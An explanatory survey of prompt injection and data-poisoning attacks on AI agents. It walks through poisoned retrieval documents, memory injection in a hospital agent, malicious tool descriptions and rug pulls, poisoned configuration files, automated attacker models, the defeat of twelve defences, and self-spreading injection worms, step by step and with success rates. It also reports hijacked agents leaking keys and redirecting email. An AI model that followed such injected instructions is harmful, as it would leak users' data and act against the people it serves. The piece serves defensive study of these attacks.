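In one experiment, researchers added five malicious texts per target question to a store of 2.68 million genuine ones, and the language model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that planting so many texts per question makes the attack easier to notice and lets the malicious texts outnumber the genuine relevant ones. Most of the 50 questions they checked had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five results. Their own attack uses a single text, which describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current.

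*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns that claim into a story. The malicious document presents the correct answer as one people used to accept, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several authorities that supposedly support the new answer. For example, to change a model's answer about who played a part in a film, the document might describe newly found studio contracts that correct an old cast list. In tests on four small language models, with one document per question, the attack succeeded on 86–91% of questions from one standard set, 74–80% from a second and 61–63% from a third.

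These rates are probably too high for a large store, because Lu and colleagues indexed only samples of the original collections. The first set had 100 poisoned documents and at most 127 genuine passages, so nearly half the store was poisoned. The third set had 9,139 genuine passages and the lowest success rate, though its questions also differed. The 2024 experiment is still better evidence that poisoned documents can be retrieved from a store of millions. *ToxicRAG* mainly adds evidence that one well-written document can change a small model's answer once it is in the model's context.

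None of these false documents needs to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands may find nothing wrong.

### Seeding the web for chatbots that search

A chatbot that searches the web uses the web as its store, and anyone can write to it. The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder mentions one with fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

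The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22% (infoDOCKET, 2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 prompts to four instances each of four chatbots, from two cities, for 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support the falsehood. The citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing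 its full set of prompts, for using obscure questions, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest that supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT and Copilot labelled two of the stories from NewsGuard's test as false and linked to fact-checkers.

Both explanations could be true. The retrieval condition is easy to meet in a data void because the attacker's page has little competition. Lawfare describes how a story that has saturated fringe outlets can fill such a gap. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across many kinds of question. That seems right if the network had changed what the models learned in training.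 But an attack through search would work mainly in data voids, which is where Alyukov and colleagues found the citations.

The Pravda network probably has little effect on chatbots' answers to ordinary questions and some effect on their answers to obscure ones. The evidence for both claims is modest, because the 416 answers came from 13 prompts that cover few topics, and the chatbots tested in spring 2025 are now old. Removing the Pravda sites from a chatbot's search results would directly test whether they change its answers.

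### Memories that an agent saves

An agent with long-term memory saves notes, facts or records of past tasks, and software adds the relevant ones to its context later. Some agents share one memory among all their users. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can poison such a memory just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, is easiest to follow with a hospital agent that looks up patients' records:

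1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B.
2. The agent accepts the explanation, writes out reasoning that leads from A to B, and saves the question and the reasoning as an example for future use.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent fetches its own earlier examples and keeps producing the same reasoning.
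4. Eventually the memory holds ordinary-looking questions about A, each with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent fetches these examples, imitates them and returns B's records.

On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of victims' later questions then triggered the false reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for attacks that swapped patients to 98.9% for attacks on one shopping agent. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

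Genuine records in an agent's memory seem to offer some protection against false ones, but not reliably. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty. After they added six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to under 7%. But they tested one pair of patients and sent only two malicious questions per attack, whereas Dong and colleagues sent 15 in most of their tests. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records but barely changed for the shopping agent.

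Giving each user a separate memory blocks the simplest version of MINJA, but an attacker can still reach that memory by emailing the user. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra poisoned personal assistants through emails and calendar invitations, for example with a false notice that a colleague's address had changed. Across five memory designs and four language models, the agents stored about 98% of these messages and later acted on the false memories about 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of the messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests.

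*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked a single poisoned tool result through later tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. It measured separately the same two conditions that apply to documents. The table covers sequences of similar tasks, using attack wording that another model had tuned against each memory system. The last column is the product of the middle two.

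| Memory system | Later tasks that fetched the poison | Share of those in which the agent followed it | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |

Graphiti did best even though it stored the poison every time. It returns short facts about how things are related, and in one case that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the poison, which was still intact in the store. The presence of a malicious entry in memory is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it is doing.

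The attack was much weaker in a harder test, where the agents switched between four kinds of work and started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory. It affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the system. But because each sequence averaged about 22 tasks, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences with Memora.

Malicious data can also multiply inside one agent's memory. If the agent follows a false rule and then saves a record of what it did, the new record contains the rule too. That record may even look like independent confirmation of the rule, because it gives the agent a precedent for its behaviour.

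### Descriptions that come with a tool

An agent learns what a tool does from a written description. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, whoever runs the tool's server writes that description. The model receives the full text, while the user often sees only a short summary.

*MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025, demonstrates an attack using a tool that appeared to add two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer, including a login key, and pass their contents to the tool in a spare input field. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. The user had to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the key.

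In a second experiment, the agent had a trustworthy tool for sending email and a malicious one for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The attack works even if the agent never runs the malicious tool, as long as the tool's description is in the agent's context.

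Checking a tool at installation isn't enough, because the server can change the tool's description afterwards, which is known as a rug pull. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes another Invariant Labs demonstration that used both methods. A tool offering a random fact of the day later changed its description and got the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through the genuine WhatsApp tool.

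A company that sells protection against such attacks ran these demonstrations, and they don't show how often the attacks succeed. Models have since become much better at resisting injected instructions, so the same descriptions might fail today. But it's harder to train models to resist instructions in tool descriptions, because these descriptions are meant to guide the model's behavior, and a model that ignored them couldn't use legitimate tools properly.

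### Configuration and skill files

Many coding agents load a file of standing instructions from the project folder at the start of each session. They also load skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task, when that task comes up. A developer can bring in a malicious version of either file by copying a stranger's project or installing a shared skill. An injected instruction on a web page could also get the agent to edit its own configuration file, which would extend the attack to all later sessions.

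Every session loads the project's configuration file, so if 20 developers share a project and each starts ten sessions a day, one changed line in that file produces 200 exposures a day. That is twice as many as the poisoned entry produced in the first example, with a tenth of the traffic. The line could also tell the agent to copy it into other projects.

SmarterArticles cites a July 2026 report by the security firm Check Point, which found that attackers had moved from single poisoned prompts to planting configuration files that agents load and trust across sessions. This is evidence that attackers use the method, but it doesn't show how often the method works.

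### Protecting what an agent stores

Defenders can label each memory entry with its source, limit who can write to the store, delete old entries, and review what is stored. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on 1,227 test cases and ten language models. The table shows how often poisoned memory produced the attacker's answer.

| Defence | All cases | One false entry | Attack split across entries | Entry that waits for a certain task |
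|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Favour reliable sources when fetching | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Check consistency before saving | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Several defences combined | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

In a split attack, an attacker might send three separate messages stating that a company has two servers, that the newer one is faster, and what the newer one's address is. Each looks harmless when the agent saves it. Favouring reliable sources works fairly well against split attacks, probably because dropping one piece can make the whole attack fail. It does little against an entry that works alone, such as one that gets the agent to add an outside recipient to each month-end report. The combined defences reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than one percentage point.

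Provenance labels look more useful as an input to other checks than as a defence on their own. The strictest policy that Torres and colleagues tested considers an entry's source along with several other factors, such as whether the entry could redirect messages. This policy and a second check when the agent fetches the entry together cut the average attack success rate to below 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on the weakest, with little loss of usefulness. The researchers didn't test this combination against an attacker who knew about it.

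Labels also have to be preserved when an agent rewrites information. If an agent turns a stranger's email into the note "Maria's address has changed" and labels itself as the source, the note no longer shows that the information came from a stranger. It is safer to give each new entry the lowest trust level of anything in the context when the agent wrote it. But an assistant that reads outside email all day would then give most of its own notes a low trust level.

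Write permissions are probably the strongest of these measures, because they don't depend on a model recognising an attack. A company can let only certain staff add documents, keep each user's memory separate, and stop agents from editing their own configuration files. For tools, Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which means the software stores a digital fingerprint of the approved description and blocks the tool if the description changes. Pinning prevents rug pulls but not descriptions that were malicious from the start, so Invariant Labs also released a scanner that looks for both, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). Tight permissions also have a drawback, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and fetching memories freely helps agents with long tasks, although it gives attackers more openings.

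Expiry limits the number of days in the formula. Deleting every entry after 30 days would cap the first example at 3,000 exposures, though the agent would also forget things its owner wanted it to remember. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid expiry by writing the entry just before the victim asks. Copies also weaken expiry, because a record the agent made yesterday has a new date even if it repeats a false rule from last month.

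Reviewers can't read every entry in a large store, but they can sort entries by how often the agent fetches them, which would put the one with 100 exposures a day near the top. Entries that name payment details or message recipients also deserve a person's attention, even if the agent rarely fetches them. Automated review is less dependable. When Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for MINJA's malicious questions, a prompt written for the hospital attack caught 131 of 135 on one set of patient records but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the 135 shopping questions, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on the patient records.

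When a reviewer finds a poisoned memory, deleting it may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into later entries. In the A-MEM runs in the *MemoryDojo* table, about 63% of the fetches that contained poison included at least one later copy. To find the copies, the team needs a log of which entries were in the context each time the agent saved a new one.

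## What changes when an AI writes the attack?

The poisoned memories in the *MemoryDojo* tests succeeded partly because a second model had tuned their wording against each memory system. Researchers first had language models attack one another to save labour. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) noted that paying people to write test attacks is expensive, which limits the number and variety a developer can collect, so they had a language model write the tests instead. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but most of the methods work just as well without permission.

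### Propose, score, select, update

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most of these attacks as a single loop. Suppose an attacker wants the email assistant to forward its owner's invoices. An attacking model proposes several emails. A test copy of the assistant reads each one, and software scores the result, for example by checking whether the copy sent the invoices. The attacker selects the most promising emails, uses them to update the search, and repeats the process. The methods differ mainly in what they update.

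Gradient search updates the text itself, one token at a time. It comes from research on altered images and normally requires access to the target model's parameters. It works less well on language because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. The software has to calculate a direction in the model's internal number space and then choose a real token nearby, and a small change in wording can change the model's response unpredictably. One well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to produce a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

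A language model can be prompted to act as the attacker without any training, since its parameters stay fixed and only the text it reads changes. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a taxonomy of 132 ways to construct an injection, such as disguising it as an error message or claiming authority. The attacking model writes one injection of each kind, then revises the ones that failed using comments from a judge model that has read what the target did. In one test, a user had asked an agent to summarise an article and send it to a colleague, and the attacker's goal was to make the agent send a phishing link. The seventh attempt, a fake error message on the article's page, succeeded. The attacker had access only to the target's visible behaviour.

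Models prompted to write attacks used to depend heavily on feedback. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model prompted without feedback produced varied injections, but only about 2% of them worked. Newer models do better even without feedback. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, given a single try, succeeded about as often as human red-teamers, and considerably more often when it could test its drafts on the target.

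Reinforcement learning updates the attacking model's parameters, so that it becomes a better attacker in general. *Learning to Inject* (2026) sets out the aim roughly as follows:

maximise, over θ, the average of R(x), where x is drawn from p_θ(x | attacker's goal, user's task)

Here θ is the attacking model's parameters, x is the text it writes, and R is a reward for getting the target to carry out the attacker's instruction. R can also include a reward for the target finishing the user's task, since a user whose task is done has less reason to suspect an attack.

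A strong target makes this training difficult because it gives out almost no rewards. A common method has the attacker write a group of, say, eight injections and shifts its parameters towards those that scored above the group's average. If each injection has a 0.1% chance of success, the share of groups with no success at all is

0.999⁸ ≈ 0.992

and a group in which everything fails equally teaches the attacker nothing. *PISmith* (2026) describes how an earlier tool, RL-Hammer, reduces the problem by also training against easier targets. Such training doesn't need a large laboratory. For *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained RL-Hammer attackers on five data-centre GPUs with 310 practice cases.

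### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with these methods and also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the method they thought most likely to beat it.

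| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
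| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

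The attack on MELON shows how an AI can adapt its attack to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the untrusted text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated search that used no information about this check still succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the attacking model full details of MELON, it quickly began writing injections that told any system producing a summary to ignore them. The injected action then no longer appeared in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

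These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attackers had large computing budgets, and when attacking detectors they could see the detector's confidence score, which outsiders often can't. The models behind the defences are also old now. The finding about test methods has held up better than the rates. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that many defences reported as effective later did poorly on more varied data and attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences limits an agent's actions by fixed rules, as CaMeL does, so the results don't count against that approach.

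On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human competitors collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison was uneven, since hundreds of people competed against one search program, but the result suggests that in 2025 a team couldn't rely on automated testing alone.

### From the Atlas attacker to GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in the company's Atlas browser. Before settling on an injection, the attacker could send drafts to a simulator, which returned the agent's predicted reasoning and actions. Outsiders don't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker had an advantage over any that outsiders might build.

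In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports, and could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. The company trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

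GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this to multiple targets. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 through self-play, in which the attacker and defenders train at the same time. In each round, the software picks a task, a defender and a place where a stranger's text could plausibly enter, such as an email body or part of a web page. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tests it on the defender up to a set limit, then submits a final version. It earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

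To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar material, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a public injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI. Part of that gap comes from being able to test drafts on the target, since GPT-5.5 also improved a lot when it could do the same. Training seems to matter most on hard problems. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

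GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the live agent, using false metadata to pose as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's text for its own earlier reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which it held GPT-Red's strongest attacks, whole datasets and all of agentic coding out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in this test.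 Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the training is less effective against attacks and in settings it didn't include.

GPT-Red's training leaves out some attacks. Its rules let it change one tool response or a few unimportant files, but not a user's standing instruction file, so it didn't practise planting the configuration files that coding agents load in every session. It has also had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in simulation, GPT-Red has found injections that agents copy into their own emails and files.

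### What cheap repetition buys

A person who writes injections by hand may give up after a dozen failures. For AutoPI, one attempt on a small open model costs about 0.6 seconds of GPU time, so 500 attempts take about five minutes. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. But that 1% may be an average across scenarios. An attempt might have a 1% chance against agent A in every scenario, but a 10% chance against agent B in a tenth of scenarios and no chance in the rest. A test that makes one attempt per scenario can't tell the two agents apart, because both average 1%.

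| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, agent A | Scenarios broken, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |

For any agent, the share of scenarios broken after k attempts at each is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given scenario. This curve flattens as p rises, so for a given average p, fewer scenarios are broken when p varies between them than when it is the same for all. Using the average p for every scenario therefore gives an upper limit on the share broken, as long as the attacker doesn't learn from failures.

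On one of agent B's vulnerable tasks, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. But a company can find those tasks and perhaps avoid them, which it can't do with agent A because agent A is vulnerable on every task.

Published results fall between the two patterns. Damianakis and Psounis tried one fixed injection on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in AgentDojo, and it broke 10.4% of scenarios. AutoPI, with a budget of several hundred adaptive attempts per scenario, broke more than 70%. If each attempt had an independent 10.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would have broken practically every scenario, so some scenarios must be much harder than others. Successful attacks clustered in the same way in Claude Opus 5's coding results. Buyers could see which pattern applies to a product if its supplier reported figures for each scenario at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

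Real attackers learn from failures, which raises their success rate. OpenAI tested an attacking model with the same number of queries, made either independently or in sequence with feedback. The model succeeded more often with feedback, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

Detection pushes the curve down. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the defender notices 5% of failed attempts and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the defender notices is

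0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

An attacker with unlimited attempts and no risk of detection would almost certainly succeed, so even a monitor that catches only one failed attempt in 20 makes a big difference. It helps much less against an attacker who practises in private and sends only the finished attack, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

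Developers who use automated red teams to generate training data usually want as many successful attacks as possible, but a November 2026 study suggests that the count can mislead them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

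| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, worst of three attacks | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The model that trained on more attacks was easier to hijack than the one that trained on fewer. The researchers think this is at least partly because once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already done, it keeps reusing it. PISmith and RL-Hammer check that their attacks vary, but they compare only the wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the tool could pass its own check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

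A gap of eight tasks out of 40 is borderline by the usual statistical standards, and the researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already succeeded on them against the untrained model. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried, which makes it more convincing. The comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that either did worse than the untrained model. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result that comes closer to showing harm, from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Adding attacks that clustered on two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

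Other attack tools get stuck in the same way. Early attackers that OpenAI trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, which is why GPT-Red trains against many defenders. Another tool, ASPIRE, broke 45.5% of its targets and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities when it only refined what already worked. When it only explored, it broke 40.0% but found 81 vulnerabilities. Repetition can also make the target look more secure than it is. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to making text look like a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker had apparently not made full use of that technique.

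The obvious remedy is to reward new techniques instead of new wordings, but then someone has to define what counts as a different technique. AutoPI uses its taxonomy to distinguish techniques. Against Qwen3.6-35B, its successful attacks covered more than 90% of the techniques listed, while no rival tool exceeded 65%. The comparison favours AutoPI because it generates attacks from the same list it uses for scoring. However, Damianakis and Psounis label every tool's attacks by the same procedure and also measure diversity without the taxonomy. An attack that fits no category on the list would still go unnoticed.

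PIPETTE, a system from the November study, gives the attacking tool extra reward for a working technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so it hadn't become safer by refusing to work.

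### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A developer that trains its own models has advantages over an outside attacker. It can see the model's hidden reasoning, test a version before outsiders can use it, and send one fix to every user. It can also keep its attacking model private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. The fall in attack success rates from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 is good evidence that these advantages are real, though much of that evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells the models.

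Attackers need only one technique that the developer's search missed, and they can choose it after the defence is in place. They also have cheap tools. AutoPI is public, needs no training and uses an open model to write its attacks, and it found working injections against Claude Haiku 5.5. Cost still protects the strongest models to some extent. Damianakis and Psounis left out Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. A criminal group that expects to steal millions could afford it.

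Automating attacks probably helps the few developers who can retrain a frontier model against their own attacker, and hurts most other defenders. A company that runs an older model, or relies on a filter tested only on fixed attacks, faces better attackers but can't retrain the model or filter. This judgement assumes that developers keep searching for attacks more widely than outsiders do. It would change if an attacker as strong as GPT-Red became public, or if developers kept training on more and more examples of the same few tricks.

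Companies that can't retrain their model can still limit what it can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and whom some customers will try to mislead, and argues that such a worker needs limits, whether human or AI. A limit of $50 per customer holds however persuasive the attacker's message is. But automation makes it easy to send the same successful message from 1,000 accounts, which would cost the company $50,000, so the company also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

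## Can an attack spread from one AI system to another?

A self-replicating injection is an injected instruction that makes an agent pass the same instruction on to other agents, so the attacker may need to send it only once. It resembles a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A worm usually gets in through a software bug, but an injection needs only an agent that reads outside text and can write text where another agent will read it.

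### How an injection copies itself

Suppose the email assistant receives a message with a hidden instruction of this kind. A full cycle has four steps:

1. The owner asks for a summary of new mail, and the message enters the assistant's context.
2. The assistant saves the instruction, perhaps as a note in its memory or a line in its configuration file.
3. In a later session the software loads that file, and the instruction takes effect again.
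4. The assistant copies the instruction into an email or a shared document. A colleague's assistant reads it, and the cycle starts again.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, break the spread of an attack into a write, a later read and a risky action. An attacker's text gets into a file, the file goes back into the model's context, and the model then does something like sending a message. They argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an agent, because a poisoned file does nothing until a model reads it. Security teams are used to asking who can change a file, but for agents they also need to ask which models will read it and what those models can do afterwards.

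Some injections can spread without the storage steps. In September 2026, OpenAI published examples that GPT-Red had found in simulation. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest. A user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email contained instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole original message at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complied, so its reply carried the hidden text to the next reader, although no instruction explicitly called for copying that text. Many mail programs quote the earlier message by default, which would pass on the hidden text even if the assistant ignored it.

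The email example and another involving files used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. A third example used GPT-5.5, which followed a series of Slack messages away from its task and reposted the injection. Cross points out that each example shows only one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents. OpenAI has seen no case outside simulated tool calls.

Researchers had built such attacks two years earlier. Morris II (2024), named after a 1988 internet worm, targeted email assistants that used retrieval. The assistant stored a malicious email, retrieved it while drafting a later reply and copied its text into that reply. Prompt Infection (2024) passed an instruction between agents working together. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the email.

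This risk has appeared in at least one real product. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT that could let an attack persist and spread like a worm through connected services. OpenAI patched it in December 2025.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For an injection,

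R = contacts × share that read the message × share of readers that adopt it

If an infected agent sends the message to 20 others, half of them read it and 20% of the readers adopt it, then

R = 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2

If one infected agent infects two more and each of those infects another two, the tenth round adds about 1,000. If better training cuts adoption to 2%, R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, falls to 0.2. The outbreak then dies out after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 agents, including the first.

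An injection dies out if R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, stays below 1. With ten readers per infected agent, that means fewer than 10% of them must adopt it. The safe adoption rate depends on the number of contacts. If an agent can write to a mailing list of 200 people, R rises to 2 even at 2% adoption. A supplier who reports only how often its model follows an injected instruction gives a company one of the three numbers it needs.

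Immune agents lower R too. If a share v of the contacts can't catch the injection, R becomes R × (1 − v), so an outbreak with R = 2 shrinks only if more than half of the agents are immune. This assumes that the immune agents are spread evenly. If they all work in one department, the injection can still spread among the others.

R is an average, and small outbreaks depend a lot on luck. In the first example, each of the 20 contacts has a 10% chance of both reading the message and adopting it. If those chances are independent, about 18% of outbreaks that start from one agent die out by themselves. An attacker can make up for this by starting several outbreaks.

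### AgentWorm and its successor

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested a complete worm on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model lasting files, messaging accounts and the ability to run commands on its owner's computer. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies. The researchers ran unmodified copies of it on a private network and infected the first agent themselves.

An infected agent could try to spread the worm by sending another agent a link to a web page, recommending a malicious shared skill, or sending the worm's text directly and asking the other agent to add it to its configuration file. The infected agent could make three attempts, each lasting up to eight exchanges. An attempt succeeded only if the target saved the worm's text, carried out its command after a restart, and then passed the text on during an ordinary conversation.

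The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The last column below uses the researchers' assumption that each infected agent meets five others per cycle.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | R with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
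| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

R is above 1 for all five models, but this assumes five contacts per cycle, which is a guess. With one contact per cycle, R would be below 1 for all of them. Real channels are also harder for a worm to spread through, because other messages compete for the agent's attention and a person may notice a strange request to change a configuration file.

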